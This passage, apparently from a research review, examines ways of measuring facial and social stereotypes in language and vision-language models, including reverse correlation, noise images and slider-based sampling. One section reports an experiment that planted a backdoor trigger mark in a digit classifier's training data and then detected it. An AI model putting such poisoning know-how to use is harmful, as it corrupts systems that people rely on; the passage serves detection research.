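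Zhao, Guilbeault and Goldberg (*Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models*, 2026) left the content even more open. They showed abstract art and inkblots to people and to two models, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.2. In one condition, respondents said what they saw. In the other, they predicted what members of a group, such as Republicans or night owls, would see. Respondents gave three objects, three concepts and a feeling in each answer. The researchers then had the same two models guess from the words alone which of two groups an answer belonged to.

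The classifier was right 46% to 60% of the time on people's own interpretations, which is near chance, 57% to 79% on people's predictions about groups, and 71% to 99.9% on GPT-4o mini's predictions. GPT-4o mini therefore predicted sharply different inkblot interpretations for Republicans and Democrats, although the people in the study barely differed. The highest figures may partly reflect the choice of classifier, since a model that shares these stereotypes will recognise them easily, but the exaggeration is still large with Llama as the classifier. This is a reason not to treat a model's picture of a group in reverse correlation as a substitute for the pictures that people have.

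Since about 2022, researchers have tested image generators for bias in much the same way. They give the generator a prompt such as "show me a CEO" and analyse the demographics of the people in the pictures, as Hausladen, Knott and colleagues (2024) describe in *Social perception of faces in a vision-language model*. The method works well for gender and skin colour, but someone has to decide what to count, so it leaves out many other details in the pictures.

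### Faces that differ in controlled ways

Photographs of real people have correlated features too. If young people smile more in the photographs, a model that responds to smiles will seem to favor young people. Hausladen and colleagues avoided this problem by using 18,000 synthetic faces. They started with 100 faces, redrew each as a man and a woman of each of three races, and then varied the age, smile, lighting and head position of every version.

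Researchers tested CLIP, a model that converts images and text into lists of numbers so that a matching picture and caption end up close together. They measured how close pictures of faces came to phrases such as "a photo of a friendly person". Age, gender and race all affected how close they came, and smiling had a larger effect than age. The faces of Black women produced extreme values across ages and expressions.

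*Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI* (Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues, 2024) compared 43 versions of CLIP with people's impressions of faces. The models matched people best on visible traits that most people judge alike, such as gender, age and happiness. Only models trained on the largest dataset produced human-like judgments of traits that a face can't show, such as trustworthiness. Training on more data therefore seems to give models subtler stereotypes, including ones that are harder to put on a checklist of biases to test for.

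Chat models make similar judgements. *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases* (Lehr, Lothe and Banaji, 2026) reports 13 experiments in which models were shown pairs of computer-generated faces and asked, for example, which person was more competent. Earlier researchers had used human ratings to find which changes make a face look more competent, then applied those changes to the same face in set amounts. The table shows how often each model picked the face that people would be expected to find more competent.

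| Model | Which person is more competent? | Whom should we hire, fund or trust with our savings? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88% | 75% |
| GPT-5 | 94% | 97% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 96% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89% | 89% |

GPT-4o also picked the less trustworthy-looking face as the likelier serial killer, human trafficker or fraudster 69% of the time. Lehr and colleagues argue that developers have trained models to be careful about race and gender but not about the shape of a face. This would fit the results from the three newer models, which all reason before answering and still showed at least as much bias as GPT-4o.

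These are large effects, but they don't show that the models picture a competent person the way people do. Suppose people's idea of competence corresponds to a direction h in the space of possible faces, and the model's template is w. Two versions of the same face differ only along h, by some distance d. If r is the correlation between w and h, and σ is the model's internal noise, the model picks the expected face with probability

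Φ(r · d / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For d = 4, a model with r = 1 and σ = 2 picks the expected face 98% of the time. So does a model with r = 0.1 and σ = 0.2. The second model's idea of competence has almost nothing in common with people's, but it is consistent, and the two faces give it nothing else to go on. With no noise at all, any positive correlation would produce a perfect score.

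The same formula casts doubt on the claim that models amplify the human bias. GPT-4o picked the expected face in 88% of trials, and Lehr and colleagues estimate that people would pick it in only 63% of the same trials. But GPT-4o is a single judge, while the human figure comes from ratings by many people who disagree with one another. The researchers say that GPT-4o's greater uniformity might explain part of the gap.

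The direction h came from an analysis of people's ratings similar to reverse correlation, but this experiment did not analyse the model's judgements this way. Reverse correlation would estimate w from the model's own choices instead of testing it against h.

Bias tests can also use real photographs if only the face is changed. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, took 48 pictures of people at work and had an image model redraw each face as a man and a woman of each of five races. The clothes, pose and room stayed the same. Four models then compared the 480 images in pairs. They usually chose the man as the higher earner and the woman as the safer person to approach. They often chose the other person as the higher earner when one of the pair was a Black woman, whatever the other person's race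 or gender.

The study also shows that the direction of a measured bias can depend on the form of the question. GPT-5 tended to pick the man when asked which of two people looked more educated. When it saw one person at a time and chose an education level from a list, it gave women the higher levels. A researcher who ran only one of these tasks would have reported a clear gender bias without learning that the other task reversed it. Reverse correlation has the same weakness because it usually relies on a single forced-choice question.

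### What falls outside these tests

Each of these designs depends at some stage on a list of stereotypes, attributes, dictionary categories or facial features. The lists are long and mostly well chosen, but there is evidence that they leave things out.

In the CLIP experiment, the biggest differences in scores came from changing the starting face. Two faces matched on race, gender, age, expression, lighting and pose, but made from different starting faces, differed more than two versions of one face that differed in race or gender. This is less surprising given that changing the starting face alters the facial proportions, clothing and background together. But it means that much of what drives CLIP's judgements was not labelled by the researchers. It might be the distance between the eyes or the colour of a collar. A method that varied all these features and traced CLIP's choices back to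 them could identify which ones matter, but an experiment with only ten adjustable attributes could not.

Bias tests can also miss stereotypes about combinations of features. Chen and colleagues could find the penalty for Black women because they tested all ten combinations of race and gender. Testing larger combinations quickly becomes impractical. The 19 attributes in *StereoTales* make 171 pairs but 969 triples, and the study analysed only the pairs. Its English-language stories contained more harmful associations about Christians than stories in some other languages. Le Jeune and colleagues think this is because the models often made the Christian character a working-class Latin American immigrant. The stereotype would then be about that combination of features, but the analysis links it to religion alone.

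Ordinary reverse correlation doesn't detect stereotypes that depend only on a combination of features. Suppose a judge picks faces that are either both young and smiling or both old and stern, and rejects the rest. Half of the chosen faces are young and half are smiling, so neither feature appears in the average, although together they determine every choice. Markov chain methods are therefore a better choice than a classification image for studying combinations.

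Tests can also get the direction of a stereotype right but miss how central it is. For example, Nicolas and Caliskan point out that Americans rate both nurses and doctors as warm and competent, but when describing them freely, they mostly use words about warmth for nurses and about competence for doctors. ChatGPT similarly described welfare recipients and unemployed people as about equally cold, but coldness made up more of its description of welfare recipients.

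Across the groups studied, direction explained only 3% to 6% of the variation in centrality, both for ChatGPT and for an older language model called SBERT. Errors in measuring direction or centrality would lower these figures, and ChatGPT's were much higher for ethnic surnames, at 27% and 37%. Still, a test that offers only a choice between "warm" and "cold" can't detect centrality. A template could, since its largest weights belong to the features that influence the judge most, at least among those that vary. But a free list of characteristics already detects centrality with less effort.

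The fourth gap is refusals, because models tend to refuse the questions whose answers would be most interesting. In the study by Bai and colleagues, models refused about 20% of the decision tests, most often those about guilt and weapons, but never refused the word association test. Lehr and colleagues tested a larger set of questions about extreme behaviour and kept only those that GPT-4o would answer. Chen and colleagues discarded 19.2% of their comparisons, mainly because of refusals but also because some choices changed when the two pictures swapped places.

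Discarded trials can change a result considerably. If 19.2% of comparisons are discarded and a group wins 80% of the rest, its share of all comparisons could have been anywhere between 65% and 84%, depending on how the discarded ones would have gone. Reverse correlation has the same weakness. A model that refuses to say which of two faces looks like a criminal will refuse 300 times in a row, but if it refuses only when one of the faces is dark-skinned, the remaining trials will give a distorted template. Asking for a picture instead can get around the problem, since some models that won't infer a trait from a face will still draw a face to match the trait.

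### What reverse correlation would have to find

Reverse correlation adds to existing bias tests only if it finds something they miss. Tests using word associations, hiring decisions and stories already show that models can have stereotypes even when they show little bias on BBQ, and these tests have covered far more models than reverse correlation has. A researcher can also find out whether a model pictures nurses as women or criminals as dark-skinned by counting those features in a few hundred generated images.

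Direct questions can also produce open-ended content, so this feature alone doesn't distinguish reverse correlation. A model can list a group's characteristics in its own words or describe what a typical member looks like. Few image studies with human participants asked for such a description, but there is little reason to leave it out when testing a model. The question takes little effort to add, and it won't affect the choice task if each runs in a separate conversation.

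Reverse correlation is most promising for finding visual details that are hard to put into words or that nobody thinks to mention. A feature counts as an addition to what existing tests find only if it was not on the experimenter's list and does not show up in the same model's free descriptions, in a large sample of its stories, or in controlled comparisons of the usual attributes. The result must also replicate with new stimuli, for the same reasons as in studies of people.

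Suppose a vision-language model judges 20,000 pairs of faces, and its classification image of a nurse has heavy eyelids. If the model's written descriptions of nurses often mention tired eyes, reading them would have revealed the same association with much less work. If the descriptions never mention tired eyes, the researcher can ask the model to pick the nurse from new pairs of faces that differ only in the eyelids. If it keeps choosing the face with heavier eyelids, reverse correlation has found a stereotype that the other tests missed.

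## Noise images shown to neural networks

A network can classify a million images in minutes, so researchers can use white noise alone, in which every pixel varies independently. They don't need a base image to reduce the number of trials. Borji and Lin (2019) did this with image classifiers in *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*. They trained a small convolutional network to recognize handwritten digits, and it classified 99.2% of new digits correctly. They then gave it a million squares of noise, each 28 pixels wide. The network had to label every square as one of the ten digits, and the researchers averaged the squares that received each label.

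The averages for 0 to 7 were easy to recognise as digits. The network labelled most of the squares as 8, perhaps because an 8 shares much of its structure with other digits. When Borji and Lin fed the averages back into the network, it labelled all of them correctly except the average for 8, which it labelled as 2.

An average can be recognisable and still describe the judge poorly. Borji and Lin also tested logistic regression, which adds up weighted pixels and so comes close to the linear judge that the method assumes. Its averages looked nothing like digits. Yet matching real digits against them gave the correct answer 47.6% of the time, compared with 25.8% for the convolutional network's averages and 10% for guessing. The network itself classifies nearly every digit correctly, so its recognisable averages leave out most of what it does.

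The results were worse for photographs. A network trained on ten kinds of object, such as frogs and trucks, produced averages that didn't resemble the objects, possibly because objects are less neatly aligned than digits. Borji and Lin then tried larger networks that sort photographs into 1,000 categories. One of them, ResNet152, sorted a million noise images without using 564 of the categories. Two others put all million images into a single category, which left nothing to compare. The researchers used small images to save computing time, which may have made the problem worse.

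Borji and Lin used about 10 million trials to find the templates of networks that told two digits apart, such as 1 and 7. For the network that classified all ten digits, the averaged noise images began to look like digits after 10,000 trials. About 100 were enough when the noise came from a generator that already drew faint digits, but these stimuli have the same drawback as latent-space faces: they contain patterns from the generator's training data.

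### An association that the accuracy test missed

Borji and Lin proposed several uses for these templates, including making a network misclassify digits and, eventually, building fairer networks. One of their experiments resembles a search for hidden stereotypes. They put a small x in the top-left corner of half of the zeros in a training set and relabelled those zeros as ones. The trained network misclassified zeros with the x, but a normal accuracy test would have missed the problem because the network classified ordinary digits almost perfectly. Its classification images showed a strong spot in that corner. The method also located a mark that made a network classify eights as nines, and another that made a network classify birds as cats.

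The researchers planted these associations, so they knew the findings were real. This is good evidence that reverse correlation can reveal something ordinary tests miss. But the case was easy because each mark always covered the same few pixels and the researchers knew where to look. A noisy-face task also keeps the eyes and mouth in one place, so it might detect a preference for dark eyelids.

### Why a network is both easier and harder to test

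Most networks give the same answer to the same image every time. In the gender experiment by Song and colleagues, 104 of the 4,092 noise parameters had a significant effect on VGG-Face's choices, compared with 12 for people, although the numbers of trials were similar (20,000 for VGG-Face and 16,000 for people). Part of the gap probably arose because the human data came from 16 people, who may have used different criteria.

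Networks can give a score instead of a choice. If a judge is perfectly linear and reports exact scores, 4,092 well-chosen images are enough to solve for all 4,092 weights. If it reports only choices, the template estimated from the same number of trials has an expected correlation of about 0.62 with the true template.

Real networks are far from linear, however. Let f(n) be a network's score for the base face with noise n added. If the noise is Gaussian with variance 1, then

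E[f(n) · n] = E[∇f(n)]

where E means the average over all possible noise patterns. The left side is a classification image made from scores. On the right, ∇f(n) is the gradient, which lists how much the score would change if each noise number changed slightly. It acts as the network's template at that one image. A linear judge has the same gradient everywhere, but a network's gradient differs from image to image. The classification image is therefore an average of many local templates, and all of them come from noisy faces, which the network may treat quite differently from real ones.

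This seems to have happened with AlexNet, an older network that Song and colleagues also tested. It had learned to recognise objects, and after retraining it classified the gender of real faces with 89.3% accuracy. But its classification image was almost uncorrelated with people's (−0.04), and its male and female prototypes didn't look male or female. A third network, with VGG-Face's architecture but trained on objects, also produced an image unlike people's. Song and colleagues conclude that AlexNet used completely different information from people, and that a network needs experience in telling individuals apart to judge gender as people do.

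Another of their tests casts doubt on the first part of that conclusion. They used each classification image as a template to score 26,902 real faces. VGG-Face's template separated women from men by 1.62 standard deviations. AlexNet's separated them by only 0.35, in the wrong direction, which is similar in size to the 0.30 from a scrambled template. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, AlexNet's template would classify about 43% of faces correctly. The network itself did far better, so the template can't be a good description of how it judges real faces. VGG-Face's template would classify about 79% correctly, compared with 98.6% for the network itself.

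Networks can also respond to patterns that people can't see. If a classification image contained such a pattern, human raters would describe a face with nothing unusual about it, so how a network's image looks to people is a poor guide to what it contains. The classification images from VGG-Face and from people correlated at 0.87 for the coarsest noise but only 0.11 for the finest.

### Faces in wood grain and blank patches

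In a noise test, a judge looks for something in an image that barely contains it. People are fairly good at this. They can see a smile in wood grain while knowing that nobody is there, an effect called pareidolia. In *Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing*, Chen, Soydaner and Saunders (2026) tested six vision models for pareidolia. They cropped face-like areas from photographs of objects and asked the models whether each was human, animal, cartoon, alien or other, with most of the categories described as kinds of face. They repeated the question with a different part of the same photograph, with the face-like area cut into 64 shuffled tiles, and with a patch of the area's average colour.

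The table shows how often the five models that accept text answered "human" for 400 areas that people had read as something else.

| Model | Face-like area | Background | Shuffled tiles | Single colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 59% | 12% | 25% | 0% |
| Qwen2-VL | 51% | 52% | 59% | 100% |
| SmolVLM | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CLIP (smaller version) | 19% | 28% | 86% | 31% |
| CLIP (larger version) | 44% | 51% | 87% | 87% |

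LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL have similar results in the first column, but only LLaVA-1.5's answers depended on the face. When the researchers asked Qwen2-VL to describe 20 single-colour patches, it reported a person in every one, for example "a person standing in a room with a white wall". It gave much the same description when they left out the image.

The wording of the question mattered as much as the choice of model. When the prompt said that the picture might contain a face-like pattern and broadened the "human" category to include such patterns, LLaVA-1.5 answered "human" for 96% of the face-like areas and for every single-colour patch. By contrast, when each category had four descriptions, including concrete ones for pictures without a face, both versions of CLIP chose "human" more often for face-like areas than for any of the controls.

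These models are small and fairly old, but larger ones also answer questions about images they haven't seen. *Learning to See Before Seeing* (2025) asked several models which of four things was visible in a missing image. GPT-5 chose a person's arm, and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose a striped wall. This is weak evidence, because the models were told to pick an option. However, *Mirage Probes* (2026) describes work by Asadi and colleagues in which vision-language models gave confident and often correct answers to questions about images they weren't given.

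In a well-designed noise experiment, a model's habitual answers weaken the real signal but don't create a false stereotype, because they don't depend on the noise. Suppose a model picks the left-hand face in four trials out of five, whatever the faces look like, and judges the faces only in the remaining one. If the software shuffles the sides, the habitual choices are effectively random. The signal shrinks to a fifth of its size, so the experiment needs 25 times as many trials to measure it equally well. With this habit, 20,000 trials are only as informative as 800 without it.

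CLIP's bias toward shuffled tiles is a bigger problem because it depends on the image's content. If noise that breaks up a face makes CLIP more likely to call it human, a classification image of "human" could mostly show broken texture. Using pairs of faces with inverted noise reduces this problem because both faces contain the same amount of noise. The effect of wording is harder to remove, and a stereotype that appears under only one phrasing of the question may be a result of that phrasing.

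### Building an image from a word's representation

Researchers who have a model's weights can calculate how to make an image resemble something to the model, instead of relying on random noise. Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026), in *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, started with a word such as "Jupiter" and recorded the activity it produced in one layer of Gemma 3 4B, a small vision-language model. They subtracted the average activity for 100 other words to isolate what was distinctive about the chosen word. Starting from a plain grey image, they then calculated how to change every pixel so that the direction of the image's activity would be closer to that of the word. After 600 such steps, which took minutes, they asked GPT-5 what the image showed.

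Using the gradient is far more efficient than averaging choices because each step adjusts all 602,112 numbers in the image. An experiment with pixel noise would need about 315,000 choices to reach a correlation of 0.5 with Gemma's template, even if Gemma were a perfectly linear judge.

Optimisation has the disadvantage of requiring access to the model's weights and internal activity, which companies don't provide for their leading commercial models. White noise analysis needs only the model's answers. The two methods also measure different things. Optimisation finds an image that matches the model's representation of a word, but the model may not use that representation when it chooses between two faces.

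So far the technique works best for animals. When the prompt named the type of thing to look for, GPT-5 recognised more than half of the animals made from Gemma's first layer, but almost none of the ten nationalities or ten famous people from any layer. This is a serious limitation, because nationalities are the closest of these categories to social stereotypes. It doesn't show that Gemma has no visual associations with nationalities, since, as Wybitul and colleagues point out, the optimisation may have failed to find them.

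Some of the images contained written words instead of a picture. In Gemma's middle layers, the representations of "apple" and "orange" were closer to white noise than to photographs of either fruit, so the image that best matches a word may not show anything meaningful. A second model, InternVL 3 8B, did not have this problem.

Using GPT-5 as the viewer would also tend to confirm familiar stereotypes and discard unexpected ones, which are the main reason to use an open-ended method. If Gemma's image of "French" showed a beret, GPT-5 would probably recognise it because it has learned the same association. If Gemma associated French people with something unusual, GPT-5 would probably not recognise the image, and the researchers would count it as a failure.

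### The missing noisy-face experiment

No published study appears to have given the standard noisy-face task to a current vision-language model and asked about a social category. Song and colleagues came closest, but their networks could only classify gender. *Deeper Interpretability of Deep Networks* (2018) applied reverse correlation to face-recognition networks, using random faces from a 3D model instead of noise. The inkblot study by Zhao and colleagues used newer models but only 12 fixed pictures, so there was no random variation to relate to the answers. In *Visual Anthropomorphism Shifts Evaluations of Gendered AI Managers* (2026), people rather than models chose the noisy faces that represented AI managers.

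Restrictions on face analysis were once a good reason not to try the method on models such as GPT-4. *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI* used CLIP, noting that face analysis was disabled in GPT-4. That reason is weaker now that *Replicating Human Social Perception in Generative AI* (2025) has collected judgements of faces from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

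The prompt used to get a model to answer can change what the experiment measures. In their study using workplace photographs with redrawn faces, Chen, Huang and colleagues told models to "approximate how people in society might intuitively judge others", even if those judgements were undesirable. A model that follows this instruction may be drawing on what it has learned about human prejudice to predict what people would pick. A classification image made from those choices would show that prediction, which could differ from what the model would pick without the instruction.

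The stimuli are another likely obstacle. *Intergroup evaluative bias in facial representations of immigrants and citizens* explains that earlier researchers carefully adjusted the standard base face to match the noise, so that the noise would distort it meaningfully. They made those adjustments for human viewers, and a model may need different ones.

Models may also make little use of fine detail. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) deleted 75% of the image data that two models passed to their language component, and the models' accuracy on questions about which objects were present fell by only about 3%. An object usually covers many parts of an image, so this doesn't prove that the models would miss a faint change around the eyes. But it is a reason to check whether they can detect one before running 20,000 trials.

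In a small pilot, researchers could show a model 500 pairs of noisy faces, ask which face in each pair looks more like a woman, and then repeat every pair with the sides swapped. If the model picks the same face after the swap, a longer run could test whether its classification image predicts its judgements of new noisy faces and of real ones. If it picks the same side regardless of the face, there is no point in asking about nurses or criminals with the same stimuli. Realistic faces and adaptive sampling avoid some of these problems, which may be why researchers have mostly used them with current models.

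## Adaptive sampling with language and vision-language models as judges

Researchers used language models in adaptive experiments with text before they tried images. Text requires less computation, because a model can judge thousands of colour codes or written descriptions without anyone generating a picture. The text experiments also exposed a problem with using models as judges that affects the image experiments.

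### Colours and lifespans

In *Recovering Mental Representations from Large Language Models with Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths asked GPT-4 about the colours of six things, including strawberries, lemons and chocolate. Each colour was written as a code of three numbers, for hue, saturation and lightness. In one version, the prompt gave the current code and an altered one, and GPT-4 picked the better match for a strawberry, as participants do in Markov chain Monte Carlo with people. In the Gibbs version, the prompt left out one of the three numbers and GPT-4 filled it in.

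The researchers compared these chains with two simpler methods: asking GPT-4 for the colour code, and showing it random codes and asking whether each one matched. They scored every method by how close its colours came to those from earlier experiments with people. The table gives averages over the six things. In the middle column, 0 means the two distributions are identical and 1 means they don't overlap.

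| Method | Difference from people's distribution | Distance from people's most likely colour |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for the code | 0.96 | 7.2 |
| Ask whether random codes match | 0.96 | 5.0 |
| Chain of choices | 0.91 | 4.8 |
| Chain of filled-in numbers (Gibbs) | 0.95 | 6.6 |

The chain of choices did best, but no method came close to people's distribution. Some of the gap is unavoidable, because the comparison divided the colours into 1,800 cells and each chain had only 500 samples. The Gibbs chain was worse than random codes at finding the most likely colour, which doesn't fit the paper's conclusion that adaptive methods clearly beat static ones.

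Similarity to people is also a questionable standard. A method that recovered GPT-4's representation of lavender perfectly would still score badly if that representation differed from people's. This may not matter much for colours, but researchers looking for a model's own stereotypes are partly looking for such differences.

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, built a chain from predictions instead of choices. For example, they told GPT-4 a man's current age and asked how long he would live. If the answer was 78, a program drew a new age at random between 1 and 78 and asked again in a fresh prompt. If GPT-4 combines each age with a general expectation about lifespans and samples its answers from the resulting probabilities, the chain's answers eventually follow that expectation, whatever the starting age.

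Most questions used 100 chains of 12 rounds each. GPT-4's most likely answers matched people's for lifespans, film lengths and four other everyday quantities. The method also produced forecasts that models tend to avoid giving, such as a median date of 2042 for superhuman AI.

In one task, where GPT-4 judged how strongly a protein switches a gene on or off, the recovered prior helped slightly to predict the model's other answers. For switching on, predictions based on the recovered prior correlated with GPT-4's judgements at 0.86, compared with 0.85 for predictions that assumed no prior knowledge. For switching off, the correlations were 0.79 with the recovered prior and 0.72 without it.

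### Faces described in words

Neither of these studies asked about social groups. *Language Models and the Missing Qualia in Face Evaluation* comes closer because its language models judged people, although from written descriptions. The researchers combined ten features to describe 2,304 faces. Five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5, rated every face from 1 to 9 on 12 traits, and 25 people imagined the faces and rated them too.

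The experiment was not adaptive, but data like these can provide a text counterpart of a classification image. Give each feature a number, such as x₁ = ½ for a smiling face and −½ for an unsmiling one, and fit

rating = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₁₀x₁₀ + error.

The weights b₁ to b₁₀ correspond to the template w. A large b₁ for "trustworthy" means the model rates smiling faces as much more trustworthy.

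This is easier than estimating a template from noise, because every combination of features appears equally often, so the features are uncorrelated. Each weight is the average rating of faces with the feature minus the average rating of faces without it. Ten features give 2,304 combinations if eight have two versions and two have three (2⁸ × 3²), and the three-version features need two weights each. For a two-version feature, the standard error of the weight is 1/24 of the standard deviation of the error term, so even small effects should be detectable.

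The same data can also reveal preferences for combinations, which a classification image misses. If x₂ stands for age, for example, adding the product x₁x₂ to the equation would show whether a model prefers faces that are either young and smiling or old and stern.

The study itself used more elaborate statistics. People and models both relied on expression and skin texture, but only people weighted features differently for different kinds of trait. People's ratings of social traits varied widely from person to person, while the five models gave very similar ratings. A model's template may therefore resemble an average human stereotype but poorly predict how any one person judges faces.

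A written description also names every feature that varies. A model might give a face with "rough" skin a low rating because of how people use the word "rough", just as the aligned Llama model seems to have treated "black" as a colour. Pictures avoid this problem because they show the features without naming them.

### Choosing between generated faces

*Probing Perceptual Priors of MLLMs via Gibbs Sampling with Interpretable Generative Controls* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2026) is the closest attempt so far at using reverse correlation to find stereotypes in chat models. (MLLMs are multimodal large language models, which here means chat models that accept images.) The judges were GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3-VL 235B and Gemini 3 Flash. Newer models have since superseded all four.

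The faces came from FLUX.1-schnell, a generator that turns text into images. Its prompt asked for an ID photo of a person against a plain white background. To make the sliders, the researchers used a tool called SliderSpace. It converted 50,000 images into lists of numbers with CLIP, found the directions along which those lists varied most, and trained a small add-on to FLUX for each direction. This gave 64 candidate sliders for faces. The researchers picked ten whose effects they could recognise and thought useful, and software labelled them:

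- eyeglasses, earrings, beard/facial hair and blue eyes
- smiling
- feminine and masculine/receding hairline
- East Asian and dark/brown skin
- child

On each trial, the computer moved one slider of the current face to a random position between 0 and 1. It then showed the model the old and new faces in random order, with a question such as "Which face better matches this adjective: criminal?" The face the model picked became the current one, and the next trial changed the next slider.

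Each chain had 2,000 trials, 200 for each slider. The researchers ran ten chains for each pairing of model and adjective, which gave 20,000 choices per pairing. They used eight adjectives for faces and 15 descriptions for paintings, objects and photographs of cities. They considered letting the models set the sliders themselves, but the models tended to move them back and forth in tiny steps.

If the models choose according to the Barker rule, the slider positions a chain visits are samples from the recovered prior. Cherep and colleagues discard the start of each chain and take the median of the remaining positions, where 0.5 means no preference.

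### Glasses, smiles and criminals

The table shows the medians for some of the main results.

| Adjective and slider | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-VL 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent: eyeglasses | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Trustworthy: smiling | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.64 |
| Trustworthy: feminine | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.48 |
| Trustworthy: eyeglasses | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
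| Criminal: masculine/receding hairline | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| Criminal: dark/brown skin | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.64 |

A median is easier to interpret when converted to how often a model would choose one end of a slider over the other. This conversion assumes that fit changes steadily along the slider and doesn't depend on the other sliders. The average median for glasses and intelligence, 0.785, means that a model would pick the face at the glasses end about 95% of the time. The average for smiling and trustworthiness, 0.645, corresponds to 77%, and Gemini's 0.87 to more than 99%.

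The clearest result is that all four models strongly linked glasses with intelligence. Glasses also had the highest average of the ten sliders for "hardworking" and "serious". Smiling had the highest average for "trustworthy", but mostly because of Gemini. For Claude and GPT-5.4, the feminine slider mattered more. The models disagreed about whether glasses make a person look trustworthy.

The masculine slider had a very strong effect on "criminal" in Gemini and almost none in Claude. The association between dark skin and crime, which most bias audits would look for, appeared in Gemini and Qwen but not in the other two. The dark-skin slider was also above 0.5 for "hardworking" in all four models, with medians from 0.55 to 0.65.

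Cherep and colleagues measured overall agreement by ranking the sliders and correlating the ranks between pairs of models. For faces, the correlations ran from 0.30 to 0.56, although some of that agreement could come from the shared generator. The correlations were higher for judging whether photographs were authentic (0.42 to 0.69) and lower for paintings (0.07 to 0.30). The models therefore share some associations about faces, but one model's results only weakly predict another's.

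### The East Asian slider

The most worrying result is that all four models had medians below 0.5 on the "East Asian" slider for "attractive", "hardworking", "intelligent" and "trustworthy". This is surprising for "hardworking" and "intelligent", since a common American stereotype is that Asian people are both.

| Adjective | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-VL 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
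| Attractive | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| Hardworking | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| Intelligent | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| Trustworthy | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Criminal | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.55 |
| Youthful | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.49 |

The row for "criminal" makes the result harder to interpret. If Gemini simply associated East Asian faces with negative traits, its median for "criminal" should be high, but it is only 0.23. Experiments in which people sort faces usually subtract the opposite category, and "criminal" is a rough opposite of "trustworthy". Subtracting "criminal" from "trustworthy" gives −0.21 for Claude, 0.00 for GPT-5.4, +0.16 for Gemini and −0.17 for Qwen, so even the direction of the bias is no longer the same across the four models.

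Cherep and colleagues point out that the models don't reject the slider for every adjective, because three of them raised it for "youthful". But that result suggests another explanation, which is that the slider also makes people look younger. This could lower the fit to both "hardworking" and "criminal" even if the models don't associate either adjective with ethnicity.

How the sliders were labeled adds to the doubt. Claude 5 Fable wrote a list of 261 possible labels for faces. An embedding model, which like CLIP measures how well text matches an image, found the labels that fit the faces better as each slider went up. Another model condensed the best five for each slider into a final label, with instructions not to give two sliders similar names. The other labels that fit well therefore show what else a slider may change.

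For the East Asian slider, the second and third candidates were bloodshot eyes and freckled skin. The second candidate for "smiling" was East Asian ethnicity. For "eyeglasses", all four runners-up were beards or stubble. Beards probably don't explain the result for intelligence, because the separate beard slider stayed between 0.50 and 0.59 for that adjective. The East Asian slider can't be checked this way because there is no separate slider for red eyes or freckles.

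Some labels also fail simple checks. A model looking for a youthful face should raise the "child" slider, but the four medians were 0.42, 0.48, 0.56 and 0.35. When models looked for rough objects, the slider labelled "textured/dusty" averaged only 0.42. "Youthful" may suggest a young adult rather than a child, which would explain the first case but not the second. The mismatches may also have arisen because the software labelled each slider with the other nine set to 0, whereas in the chains those nine could have any value.

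Cherep and colleagues warn that their results describe the whole system of generator, sliders and judge. The East Asian result alone doesn't establish that the models judge East Asian people less favorably, but it is a good reason to test the models with faces that differ only in ethnicity, as Chen, Huang and colleagues did with workplace photographs.

### What ten sliders leave out

The researchers also checked which kinds of people the sliders could produce. They ran a chain for each of ten descriptions, such as "woman", "black person" and "elderly person", with Qwen as the judge, and asked Gemini whether the resulting faces matched. Every face matched for eight of the descriptions, but only 20% matched for "hispanic person" and none matched for "elderly person".

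FLUX can presumably draw elderly people, since the prompts used to train the sliders included many of them, but the ten chosen sliders don't produce them. If a model associated intelligence with old men, this experiment would show only the glasses.

Choosing ten sliders out of 64 also reintroduces the researcher's own expectations. Almost any researcher would think to check ethnicity, gender, age, facial hair, glasses and smiling. The chains can still find unexpected links between these familiar features and adjectives. For example, Claude's median for glasses was 0.80 for "fun" but 0.28 for "trustworthy". A researcher would be unlikely to predict that difference, but could easily test it by showing Claude new faces with and without glasses.

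### The comparison with direct prompting

The experiments tested a narrower claim than the one in the paper's abstract, which says that the method finds priors "invisible to direct prompting". The abstract's claim would be the strongest argument for adaptive sampling if it were shown to be true.

Cherep and colleagues compared the chains with two simpler methods. Both started from a random face and moved one slider through its range while the other nine stayed fixed. In the first, the model rated each image from 1 to 10 for how well it matched the adjective. In the second, the model chose the better match from two images in the same series. Both methods gave flatter results than the chains, and they often ranked the sliders differently.

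The rating method gives flat results partly because of how the researchers converted the ratings. They took the median of the slider positions, weighted by rating. Suppose a model gives a face the lowest rating, 1, with no glasses and the highest, 10, at the other end of the slider, with a steady rise in between. The weighted median is then only about 0.68. The chains' average for glasses and intelligence was 0.785, so the rating method would give a weaker association than the chains even if the model's ratings spanned the full scale.

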